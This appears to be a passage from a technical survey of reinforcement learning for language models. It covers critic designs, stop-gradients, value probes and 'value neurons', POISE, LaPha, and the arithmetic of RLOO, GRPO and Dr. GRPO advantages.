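The term $I(Z;V \mid L)$ measures the information the features carry about the return within a level, such as whether an enemy is close. The bracket measures the information that comes from knowing the level. If every state in one level had a return of 10 and every state in another had a return of 2, the first term would be zero and the critic would predict returns entirely by telling the levels apart.

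A training prompt plays much the same role for a language model as a level does for a game agent. The critics described earlier mostly learned how hard each problem was for the policy, which is the prompt-specific part of the value. If the bound is applied to prompts, however, it is about nine times smaller with 17,000 prompts than with 200 levels, for the same amount of information.

Garcin and colleagues also argue that one compact set of features generally can't be ideal for both the policy and the critic. In their assembly-line example, the most compact features for the critic would record only the expected reward. A policy given only those features could not tell good parts from defective ones, so it would do best to reject every part, because accepting a defective one ends the episode. This argument depends on the features having limited capacity. A large language model's hidden state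 has thousands of dimensions, so capacity is less likely to force a trade-off between the two tasks.

### Two opposite findings about value training

Other game researchers had disagreed about whether a policy should learn to predict value at all. Cobbe and colleagues trained value information into the policy's network in PPG, and reported faster learning and better results on new levels. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that PPO agents with a shared network tended to do better on new levels when their value loss was higher. According to Garcin and colleagues, who set out the disagreement, a high value loss implies that the features hold little value information. Cobbe's group and Raileanu and Fergus both reported that fully separate networks worked better than ordinary shared ones.

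In ordinary PPO with a shared network, the value loss updates the policy's network on every batch, whereas in PPG it does so only during separate auxiliary phases, each of which pools the data from 32 PPO rounds. Even when PPG uses a shared network, a stop-gradient prevents the value loss from updating the shared layers during the PPO rounds.

In Garcin and colleagues' runs, a PPO round used 16,384 time steps of play, while PPG's auxiliary phase used 524,288. PPG also made four times as many value updates to the policy's network as shared PPO did, so if value training were harmful in itself, PPG should have done worse. To find out why it didn't, the team varied the amount of data in the auxiliary phase. The extra updates increased the information about the level in the policy's features. The information about value and the agent's scores rose only when the value training used large and varied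 batches.

Their explanation is that varied data favors value features that hold across levels over features that identify a single level. They also suggest that the policy benefits from any information that holds across levels, whether or not it concerns value. Two other results support this idea. Randomly altering the images, which makes the training data more varied, improved scores for all three algorithms. Training the policy's features to predict the game's dynamics helped PPG and DCPG, which use large batches, but not PPO.

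The team tried to train value into the policy directly from small batches by adding MICo, a training objective that spaces out features according to differences in value. This objective usually lowered scores across the three algorithms. In the separate PPO policy, it raised the share of the available value information in the policy's features from 90.1% to 98.6% and the share of level information from 52.3% to 84.7%, but reduced information about the agent's actions from 99.9% to 87.5%.

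PPG's auxiliary phase, by contrast, may have added little value information that an ordinary policy lacked. With separate networks, PPG's policy extracted 94.1% of the available value information, compared with 90.1% for PPO's policy, which had no value training. The standard errors were 2 and 4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Both policies' features held most of the value information on the screen, even though the policies learned from scratch, without the pretraining that gives a language model many features before reinforcement learning starts.

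When the team applied the MICo objective to a separate PPO critic, the critic captured essentially all of the available value information, up from 93.7%, but the agents scored worse. The team attributes the drop to the critic's influence on which situations the agent visits. Scores rose sharply when the team also trained the policy's features to predict advantages, although doing that alone had made no noticeable difference.

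Language models with a shared trunk are usually trained on a schedule closer to ordinary PPO than to PPG. The value loss updates the trunk after every batch of a few hundred responses, many of them to the same prompts. An auxiliary phase that pooled 32 batches of 512 responses would have 16,384 responses to train on. If the explanation from games also holds for language models, value training on the pooled responses would be less likely to teach the policy to recognise individual prompts.

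### Blocking the critic's gradient in a transformer

The game agents used convolutional networks, which differ greatly from language models. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2025) compared three designs using a small transformer modelled on GPT-2. The transformer took recent observations from a simulated robot, such as joint positions and speeds, as a sequence and produced the robot's next movement.

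In the first design, the policy and critic had separate transformers. In the second, they shared one transformer and both losses updated it. In the third, they also shared one, but only the policy's loss updated it because the trainer blocked the critic's gradient. One list in the paper swaps the labels of the two shared designs, but the paper's text and graphs agree on which was which. The team trained each design three times from different random starting weights.

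The separate design and the gradient-blocked design performed about equally well, but performance collapsed when both losses updated the shared transformer. On HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, the gradients in this third design kept growing to extreme values, while those in the other two stayed stable.

Kachaev and colleagues conclude that the policy's and the critic's gradients conflict. The collapse is clear evidence that sharing can fail badly, but growing gradients don't show that the two losses pulled the features in opposite directions. Another possible cause is the team's use of TD3, which trains the critic differently from PPO. A TD3 critic predicts the return for a given observation and action, and its training target is the next reward plus a prediction made by a slowly updated copy of the critic. An error in the shared transformer can therefore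 enter the targets and grow from one update to the next.

PPO for language models is less prone to this kind of runaway error. At $\lambda = 1$ and without a KL penalty, the critic's target is the checked outcome of the response, which the critic's errors can't change. That outcome also usually lies between 0 and 1. A running robot can collect reward at every step of a long episode, so the returns, and the critic's errors in predicting them, can become much larger. A shared trunk could still harm a language model's policy, but the explosion on HalfCheetah is weak evidence that it would.

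The success of the gradient-blocked design is more relevant to value features, because its critic could use only the features that the policy's loss had produced and was still accurate enough to train a policy as good as the one from separate networks. This may be easier in TD3 than in PPO, because TD3 trains the policy to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The policy's loss therefore passes through the critic and may favor features that the critic can use.

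### Adapters and stop-gradients in language models

For language models, the early comparison by Stiennon and colleagues favored a separate critic, but that critic also had a better starting point. Hydra-RLHF, the adapter design from 2023, has a separate version, in which the policy and critic have their own adapters, and a joined version, in which they share them.

Joining the adapters saves little memory. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the frozen weights take about 14 GB, and each set of adapters takes about 1.1 GB if it is 1% of the model's size. Separate adapters then bring the total for these parts to about 16.2 GB, and joined adapters bring it to about 15.1 GB, which is 7% less. The joined version saves more computation, because it needs only one pass over the text. But it could worsen competition between the two losses. An adapter of rank 16 can change a weight matrix in only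 16 independent directions, and the policy and critic would have to share them.

A stop-gradient design also needs only one pass. *ADAPT* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used this design in a language model that steers a robot through a dark, simulated factory. The model receives four-channel sound, which indicates a target's direction, and depth measurements, which show nearby obstacles. After supervised training on example routes, PPO trains the model to choose whether to move forward, turn left, turn right or stop.

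The policy and the critic both use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The value head is a small multi-layer network behind a stop-gradient. Huang, Fu and colleagues say they chose this design because a second full model would double a large computation, and because the two losses could interfere if both updated one model, particularly while the critic is still adapting to the scale of the returns. This concern about interference is consistent with the earlier calculation that the value loss changes a shared trunk most when the critic's predictions are furthest off.

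The critic in ADAPT also receives an input that the policy doesn't, the fraction of allowed steps remaining. For example, the robot might hear the target straight ahead, ten moves away. It should move forward whether it has 200 steps left or five, but it can reach the target only if it has 200. The critic therefore needs the remaining time to predict the return accurately, while the policy can choose its next move without it. Feeding the fraction directly into the value head lets the critic use it without training the shared layers to track time.

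In factories not used in its training, ADAPT reached the target in 90.6% of attempts without background noise and in 60.0% with loud machinery nearby. PPO can therefore work well with a stop-gradient critic, but the sensors, the supervised training and a new reward design also affected these results, so they don't show how much the stop-gradient contributed.

*TRIAGE* (2026) includes a value head on the policy's own network as a baseline. The paper's method, also called TRIAGE, uses a second language model to classify each of an agent's actions as making progress, exploring, achieving nothing or doing damage. The value baseline instead learns a score for each action from the final outcomes. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on text-based household tasks (ALFWorld), questions that require searching (Search-QA) and simulated online shopping (WebShop). The table shows the percentage of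 tasks solved.

| Method | ALFWorld | Search-QA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.6 | 43.3 | 70.1 |
| PPO with a learned critic | 81.7 | 45.3 | 71.5 |
| Value head on the policy's network | 85.2 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| TRIAGE | 87.5 | 48.1 | 77.2 |

The ALFWorld and WebShop figures are averages of ten runs. On ALFWorld, the shared network beat PPO by 3.5 points, about three standard errors, so the difference is probably real. On WebShop, the scores were too close to tell which method was better. Search-QA had only one run per method.

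A value head on the policy's network can therefore be at least as useful as PPO's critic. But the table compares complete methods and includes only one version of the shared network, so it can't show whether the gain came from sharing the network, from how the method used the predicted values, or from any effect of the value loss on the shared layers.

The WebShop result points to a weakness of learning values from outcomes. Agents in WebShop often click an option they have already selected, which hardly changes the page. According to *TRIAGE*, a value head trained on outcomes therefore can't distinguish the useful first click from the useless repeat. The same difficulty may explain why critics' predictions are flat on maths problems, where the hidden states before and after a token are also nearly identical.

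### A language model with and without value gradients

In *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a value loss should update a language model's shared layers. Their method, LaPha, trains Qwen2.5 models to solve maths problems in several steps using a Python tool. During training, a tree search tries different next steps from each partial solution, and a program checks the final answers.

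LaPha doesn't train its value head to predict the chance of success. The target is a measure of distance between hidden states. For each partial solution, LaPha averages the transformer's hidden states over all tokens, subtracts the average for the prompt, and maps the result to a point in a Poincaré ball. This is a model of curved space in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge, leaving more room for the branches of a search tree to spread out. The potential of partial solution $i$ is

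$$V(i) = \frac{d_i^{\text{root}}}{d_i^{\text{root}} + d_i^{\text{goal}}},$$

where $d_i^{\text{root}}$ is the distance from the prompt and $d_i^{\text{goal}}$ is the distance to the nearest correct solution that the search found. The potential is 0 at the prompt and 1 at a correct solution. If one step takes the model from distances of 2 and 3 to distances of 3 and 1, the potential rises from 0.4 to 0.75.

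The policy receives each change in potential as a reward, here 0.35. If LaPha simply adds these rewards along a path, the intermediate potentials cancel and the total is the final potential. A correct solution then earns 1. A wrong solution at a distance of 4 from the prompt and 1 from a correct solution earns 0.8, because its hidden states resemble those of a correct one.

The policy's loss is a variant of GRPO, so it needs no critic. The value head is a single linear layer followed by a sigmoid function, which keeps its prediction between 0 and 1. LaPha trains it to match the potential by minimising the squared error, and adds the two losses:

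$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{value}} .$$

In one version the value loss updated the whole transformer, while in the other a stop-gradient restricted it to the value head. All other settings were the same. The stop-gradient version stayed closer to the starting model's behavior at first, but its value error then fell more slowly and its accuracy levelled off earlier. It averaged 67.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 76.4% for the other version.

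Xia and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the value loss changes the model's features so that progress is easier to read from them, and that this also improves the model's solutions. With simulated robots, by contrast, letting both losses update the transformer led to collapse. Sharing should be safer in LaPha because its transformer is already pretrained, its value loss has a low weight, and its predictions and targets are both confined to the range from 0 to 1.

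The lower value error may not mean that the features became more informative about progress, because the target depends on the hidden states that training changes. Training may instead have rearranged those states so that the distances are easier to predict. This problem doesn't arise for an ordinary critic trained on checked answers, since changing its features doesn't change whether an answer is correct.

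The gain in accuracy doesn't have that problem, because a program checks the answers, but it has several possible causes. The value loss changes the distances between hidden states, and LaPha uses these distances to reward the policy. The value head also influences which branches the search explores during training. A less accurate head could therefore give the policy worse examples, even if the policy didn't use value features to choose tokens.

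In another of the paper's comparisons, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 79.6% on MATH500 with distances measured in the curved space, 70.5% with ordinary straight-line distances, and 77.4% with a simple reward for steps that lay on a path to a correct answer. The choice of distance made about as much difference as letting the value loss update the transformer, so the benefit of the value loss may be specific to LaPha's unusual target.

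There is better evidence that LaPha's value head learned something about correctness. During training, the solutions it rated highest were correct more often than the average solution, and the difference grew. When the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model used the head to guide a search with 128 simulations per problem, its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 79.6% to 88.2%. The shared hidden states therefore contained information about correctness that the head could use. The search used that information to choose among solutions, so the improvement doesn't show that the policy uses it to write them.

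The low score of the stop-gradient version also needs an explanation. Xia and colleagues introduce this comparison in a part of the paper that uses Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In their main results, that model scores 73.8% on MATH500 with a Python tool before LaPha's training, and 76.0% without the tool after training with DAPO, a critic-free method. If the comparison used the same model and a similar test, the stop-gradient version ended about 7 points below its starting point, while the version without the stop-gradient gained less than 3. Most of the 9-point difference would then come from training that made the model worse. A stop-gradient alone should not cause that, since the policy is still trained on its own loss.

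## Do policies encode expected reward even when no critic trained them?

A probe on a language model's hidden states can often predict whether the model will solve a problem, even when the model was trained without a critic. Such training must therefore supply at least some of the information that a value head needs. How much is harder to determine, because a probe can also succeed by detecting simple signs of difficulty, such as a long question.

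Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a value head to predict, before a model had proposed an answer, whether it could answer a question. The head worked to some extent on new kinds of question, but its probabilities were less reliable on them. Cencerrado, Masdemont and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained linear probes to make a similar prediction from hidden states recorded after the model had read a question but before it wrote anything. Probes trained on trivia carried over to other factual questions but did poorly on maths.

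In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) put simple reinforcement-learning problems in the prompt of Llama 3 70B and found features that tracked prediction errors like those of a critic. Pretraining can evidently produce some machinery for predicting reward. But the rewards came from the problems in the prompt, so it doesn't follow that a model predicts the reward for its own answers.

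### A few coordinates that predict success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) tested whether information about success is spread across the whole hidden state or concentrated in a few of its entries. A hidden state in Qwen-2.5-7B has 3,584 entries, which they call neurons.

Their value probe is a small network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The language model writes a response of $T$ tokens and earns a reward $r$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The team then trains the probe, leaving the language model unchanged, by temporal-difference learning, which minimises the squared prediction errors along the response:

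$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})\big)^2 + \big(r - V(s_T)\big)^2 .$$

Here $s_0$ is the prompt and $\gamma$ is 0.99999. Only the last term contains the reward. The others bring neighbouring predictions closer, so information about the outcome gradually reaches earlier positions. Xu and colleagues prefer this to predicting $r$ directly at every position, because direct prediction could let the probe rely on fixed properties of the question. But their main test uses only $V(s_0)$, which is predicted before the response begins and so can depend only on the question.

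The test measures the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the probe gives a random solved problem a higher value than a random unsolved one. Guessing gives 0.5. Xu and colleagues ranked the coordinates by the total size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones in steps. The AUC stayed nearly level even when only 1% remained, about 36 coordinates in the 7B model. They call these remaining coordinates value neurons. They found the same pattern in Qwen, Llama and Phi models, and in tasks including maths, programming and following instructions.

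The level curve shows that 36 coordinates are enough for the prediction, but others may hold the same information. If hard questions slightly changed hundreds of coordinates, many different sets of 36 might work equally well. Training new probes on random sets of 36 would show whether the chosen set predicts better than others.

Ranking by weight can also mislead when coordinates differ in scale. A coordinate that ranges from −10 to 10 with a weight of 0.1 contributes up to 1 in either direction. One that ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 with a weight of 1 contributes at most 0.1, yet it would rank higher.

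Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to look for value features. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning that encourages randomness, the best policy satisfies

$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ sets how random the policy is. They offer this as motivation and not as proof, and the link is indeed loose, because the formula contains only the difference between $Q$ and $V$. Suppose one state offers two tokens with action values of 0.9 and 0.4, and another offers two with 0.6 and 0.1. The best policy gives the same probabilities in both states, although their values differ by 0.3. A policy can therefore be optimal without representing expected reward.

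Pretraining may provide a better reason. Solutions to hard problems probably tend to be longer and contain more false starts, so recognising a hard problem would help a model predict the text that follows.

### How much does question length explain?

Longer questions are often harder, so Xu and colleagues compared their probe with a predictor that uses only question length. The table shows the AUC on MATH500 and on ARC, a set of school science questions.

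| Model | MATH500, value neurons | MATH500, question length | ARC, value neurons | ARC, question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The value neurons averaged 0.67 and question length averaged 0.62. Both did better than a linear probe on the full hidden state, which averaged 0.60, and asking the model how confident it was, which averaged 0.52. For the smallest model, question length was a better predictor than the value neurons on both sets.

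The advantage over question length may be smaller than it looks, because the paper reports each AUC at the pruning ratio that worked best. The test sets are also small. The paper's settings reserve a fifth of the data for testing, which is 100 problems for MATH500, so an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05.

A probe trained on MATH500 problems with Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.69 on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. The probe's signal therefore carries over to new problems, but question length predicts almost as well there, with an AUC of 0.66.

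A probe could also predict success from the topic of a question. If a model is good at algebra and bad at geometry, the probe could do this just by telling the two subjects apart. A useful control would be to predict the model's success from a different model's hidden states. If this worked equally well, the probe would probably be using general properties of the question rather than anything specific to the policy.

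Prediction is easier at the last token of the response, where the AUC was mostly above 0.8 on Minerva Math. The hidden state at that point can reflect the whole solution, so the task is closer to checking an answer than to predicting a reward.

### What happens when the coordinates are set to zero?

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model needs these coordinates by setting the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time while Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo worked on MATH500 problems. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had trained this model with GRPO, which has no critic. It normally solves 75.2% of the problems.

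The table shows its accuracy after the team removed 1% of coordinates, chosen in several ways. The next-token coordinates come from a probe trained to predict the next token instead of the reward. Wanda is a pruning method based on the sizes of both weights and activations.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
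| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

Removing the value neurons did far more damage than removing any other set tested. The model depends on these neurons, but they may do more than predict reward. When they were removed at layer 5, the model solved almost nothing, and losing an estimate of its chances of success shouldn't by itself stop a model from doing arithmetic. Removing the neurons Wanda selected in layer 3 also cut accuracy by 27 points, although Wanda uses no information about reward.

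Removing the coordinates with the largest weights in a next-token probe did no harm, which is also odd because the model writes its solutions by predicting tokens. Large probe weights therefore don't reliably identify the coordinates the model depends on.

Xu and colleagues argue that the value neurons are specific to reward because removing them at layer 2 hardly affected factual recall. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on PopQA and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on EntityQuestions. By comparison, accuracy fell by 38 points on MATH500, 40 on GSM8K and 16 on ARC.

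However, factual questions also have an expected reward, the chance of a correct answer, so comparing the two tasks separates recall from reasoning but doesn't isolate reward. Longer responses also give a damaged model more chances to go wrong. If the damage caused a fatal error at 0.2% of tokens, a 10-token answer would avoid such an error 98% of the time, and a 500-token solution only 37% of the time. Testing the model on long texts that require little reasoning would help separate the effect of length from the effect of reasoning.

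A few coordinates in a transformer often have unusually large activations, and removing them can disable the model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their value neurons may overlap with such coordinates. At layer 2, they tested removing four known kinds of unusual weights and activations. The most harmful of these removals lowered MATH500 accuracy by 9.4 points, while removing the value neurons lowered it by 38.2. Known outliers therefore don't seem to explain the layer 2 result, but the paper doesn't report this comparison for layers 3 and 5, where removing value neurons did the most damage.

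Another open question is whether probes trained on different responses would select the same coordinates. The paper calls its interventions preliminary. It mentions an independent replication by Nell Watson but does not give the replication's results.

### Signs of progress within a response

The same paper looks for coordinates that track changes in value as a response unfolds. It calls these dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. The team estimated the value after each paragraph by sampling continuations, then trained another probe to predict the change from the previous paragraph.

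They kept only changes larger than 0.3 in training and testing. For the 7B model, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated changes averaged 0.28 across layers, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 reduced the correlation to 0.15. The hidden states therefore contain some information about large gains and setbacks, but the probe recovered little about smaller ones.

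The probe also uses information that a critic lacks during generation. The team normalised each coordinate using its mean and standard deviation over the whole response, so the inputs for an early paragraph depend partly on later text.

The information was still useful for choosing between solutions. For each paragraph of a solution, the model wrote four candidates and the probe selected one. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% when selecting at random and 67.3% when selecting by the model's own estimate that a candidate was correct. As with LaPha's value head, a search procedure used the prediction, so the gain doesn't show that the policy uses the prediction when writing.

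### Using the policy's hidden states as a baseline

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) replaces PPO's critic with a probe. The method, POISE (Policy Optimization with Internal State Value Estimation), predicts how often the policy will solve a given problem and subtracts that prediction from the reward.

For Qwen3-4B, the probe takes the average hidden state over the last ten tokens of the prompt and the average over the last ten tokens of the reasoning, both from layer 19. It also takes three averages of the policy's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the policy was about each next token. The probe combines these 5,123 inputs by linear regression, whereas a full-size critic would need another 4-billion-parameter model.

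The regression target for each response is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, so the probe learns to estimate how difficult the problem is for the policy, not whether that response is correct.

Choi and colleagues compared the probe with a separate critic the same size as the policy, using four models and five datasets. The probe had a lower average error in 16 of the 20 combinations and a higher correlation with the measured success rates in 18. For Qwen3-4B on maths problems from DAPO-Math, the probe's correlation was 0.87 and the critic's was 0.68.

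The comparison is unequal because the probe receives a full response, while the critic receives only the prompt. A separate test on Qwen3-4B shows how much the response helps.

| Input to the probe | Correlation with the success rate |
|---|---|
| Response length | 0.49 |
| Hidden states from the prompt | 0.57 |
| Entropy | 0.78 |
| Hidden states from the reasoning | 0.82 |
| Prompt states, reasoning states and entropy | 0.83 |

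Given only the prompt, the probe had a lower correlation than the critic's 0.68, although the two tests may not be exactly comparable. Most of the probe's advantage therefore seems to come from access to an attempt at the problem. The critic also had only 4,096 examples to train its billions of weights. On one programming dataset, the critic learned almost nothing, with a correlation of 0.06.

The strong result for entropy makes value probes harder to interpret. Entropy is computed directly from the policy's token probabilities, and a policy may be less certain on problems it often fails. Expected reward can therefore be easy to predict even if no part of the network represents it separately. A probe on hidden states may be detecting only uncertainty about the next token.

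### Keeping the probe from biasing the policy

A baseline must not depend on the response whose advantage it helps to calculate, but POISE's probe uses features of a response. The method therefore samples two responses to each prompt and exchanges their baselines. With $R^{(i)}$ for the reward of response $i$, $\phi^{(i)}$ for its features and $g$ for the probe,

$$A^{(1)} = R^{(1)} - g(\phi^{(2)}), \qquad A^{(2)} = R^{(2)} - g(\phi^{(1)}).$$

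The two responses are independent once the prompt is fixed, so the exchanged baselines add nothing to the expected gradient.

Suppose the policy is equally likely to write a confident response or a hesitant one, and both are correct. The probe predicts 0.7 from the confident response and 0.3 from the hesitant one. If each response's own prediction were its baseline, the advantages would be 0.3 and 0.7, and the policy would learn to hesitate more often even though both responses get the same reward. After the exchange of baselines, the average baseline for either response is 0.5, so the two updates cancel on average.

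The trainer refits the probe at every step on recent responses, with the reward of the other response in each pair as the target. It calculates the current baselines before refitting, so the new rewards can't leak into them.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems in several ways, each using the same total number of responses per update. The scores are averages over seven maths benchmarks.

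| Method | Responses per prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 25.8% |
| POISE, each response sets its own baseline | 1 | 40.7% |
| POISE, prompt features only | 1 | 47.5% |
| PPO with a separate token-level critic | 1 | 49.3% |
| POISE | 2 | 50.1% |

The low score without the exchange suggests that the bias is a serious problem in practice. The paper gives no error bars, so POISE's small lead over PPO could be due to chance. In a second experiment covering six subject areas, POISE averaged 58.1% over 17 benchmarks and PPO averaged 57.2%. With a 7B OLMo model, the scores were 49.9% and 49.3%.

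A linear probe that makes one prediction for the whole response thus did about as well as a critic that predicts a value at every token. This fits the earlier evidence that ordinary critics mostly learn how hard a problem is. PPO also used $\lambda = 1$ here, so its critic served only as a baseline and could do less to assign credit to individual tokens.

POISE resembles a value head behind a stop-gradient because training the probe never changes the policy's layers. Its success shows that blocking the value loss's gradient doesn't necessarily weaken a policy, even though the stop-gradient version of LaPha performed badly.

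### What pretraining supplies and what reinforcement learning adds

Most of the models in these two studies were trained without a critic. Direct preference optimization (DPO), listed in the table, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and needs no value loss.

| Model | Training before the test | Could a value loss have changed its trunk? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Pretraining | No |
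| Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo | Pretraining, then GRPO | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B-PPO-Zero | Pretraining, then reinforcement learning, apparently PPO | Only if the critic shared the trunk |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO | Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B and 7B | Pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's responses | No |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Includes reinforcement learning, with few published details | Unknown |

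The DeepSeek distilled models had no reinforcement learning after pretraining, but the predictions of POISE's probe still had a correlation with the success rate on DAPO-Math of 0.83 for the 1.5B model and 0.78 for the 7B model. The probe used entropy and features of the response, so these correlations don't show how well the models represent value before they start writing.

Xu and colleagues looked for the origin of their value neurons by training separate probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and on the two models derived from it. With each set limited to 1% of coordinates, or 36 neurons, the base model's set shared about 16 neurons with each derived model's set, and the two derived models' sets shared about 14 with each other. Random sets of this size would share fewer than one on average.

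The selected positions therefore largely come from pretraining. But all three models inherited the same scales and outlying coordinates, which could make similar probes select the same positions even if those positions had no special connection with reward. In a separate test with Qwen-2.5-14B-SimpleRL-Zoo, the positions selected by probes trained on different datasets also overlapped more than random sets would. The paper doesn't report how accurately the base model's probe predicted success, or how much overlap there would be between two probes trained on the same model and dataset. Without those figures, we can't tell from the overlap whether reinforcement learning moved or strengthened the value features.

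In POISE, the probe's accuracy on validation problems stayed stable during critic-free training as Qwen3-4B's average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65. This suggests that the policy updates didn't erase the information the probe uses, though the trainer kept refitting the probe to follow any changes in it.

Finding value features in a policy trained with a shared critic is therefore weak evidence that training the critic created them. The value loss could still strengthen them. For example, a probe might have an AUC of 0.67 on the base model, 0.72 after training with a stop-gradient between the value head and the trunk, and 0.75 after the same training without the stop-gradient. If a separate critic supplied the advantages in both runs, only the 0.03 difference between them could come from the value loss reaching the trunk.

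## What do GRPO and leave-one-out baselines remove, and what do they leave?

RLOO and GRPO replace the critic's predictions with a baseline computed from the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. No network learns to predict reward, so there is no value loss to change the policy's features. The policy gradient still changes them, and it may itself carry some information about value.

### RLOO

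RLOO treats a whole response as a single action. For each prompt the policy writes $k$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the other $k-1$, which makes its advantage

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j .$$

The trainer multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by $A_i$ and averages over the $k$ responses. The log-probability is a sum over tokens, so every token in a response gets the same advantage.

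Kool and colleagues proposed the leave-one-out baseline in 2019, and *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied it to RLHF. The policy samples the responses independently, so a response's baseline doesn't depend on its own tokens, and subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. But the baseline is a noisy estimate of the policy's average reward on the prompt. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy solves a problem half the time, the average of three other rewards has a standard error of 0.29.

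### GRPO

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a maths model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It keeps PPO's clipped objective but calculates the advantage from the group's mean and standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_k)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_k)} .$$

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a maths problem and only the first is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$.

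| Response | Reward | Mean of the others | RLOO advantage | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Each of the other three | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The group mean includes the response's own reward, which seems to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the response. In fact, this only changes the scale. If $b_i$ is the RLOO baseline, the rewards add up to $R_i + (k-1)b_i$, so

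$$R_i - \text{mean} = R_i - \frac{R_i + (k-1)b_i}{k} = \frac{k-1}{k}\,(R_i - b_i).$$

The RLOO advantage is therefore the mean-centred reward times $k/(k-1)$. In the example the factor is 4/3, which turns 0.75 into 1 and −0.25 into −1/3. A small change in the learning rate would have the same effect, so the main difference between the two methods is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, so the advantages depend only on the scores. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 responses to each question, and training raised their 7B model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%. Those figures compare the model before and after GRPO, so they don't show how PPO would have done.

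### What the division does, and two variants

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out GRPO's update for rewards of 0 and 1. If $c$ of the $k$ responses are correct, the update for the prompt is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{c(k-c)}}{k},$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct responses and $\bar s_-$ is the same average over the incorrect ones. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$.

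With eight responses, $\sigma$ is 0.33 for a single success and 0.5 for an even split. If the difference between the average gradients of successful and failed responses is equally large in both groups, GRPO's update for the single success is 66% as large as for the even split. Without dividing by $\sigma$, it is 44% as large. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that GRPO gives the largest advantages to nearly unanimous groups. The single success gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each success in an even split, but the even split still produces the larger total update.

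In large groups, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the objective for each problem from the policy's success rate $p$ to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. An extra percentage point of success then counts 2.3 times as much on a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time as on one it solves half the time. This favours very hard and very easy problems over those in between. It may help the policy make progress on hard problems, but the objective is no longer the average success rate.

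Dr. GRPO (2025) no longer divides advantages by the standard deviation. It also stops dividing each response's loss by the response's length. Under GRPO, that division gives each token of a failed 1,000-token response a tenth of the penalty it would get in a failed 100-token response, so a policy can weaken the penalty per token by writing longer wrong answers. Dr. GRPO removes this incentive. Both changes alter the size of the update. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the standard deviation shrinks the advantages almost threefold in a group of eight with one success, while removing the length from the denominator can increase the loss a thousandfold or more.

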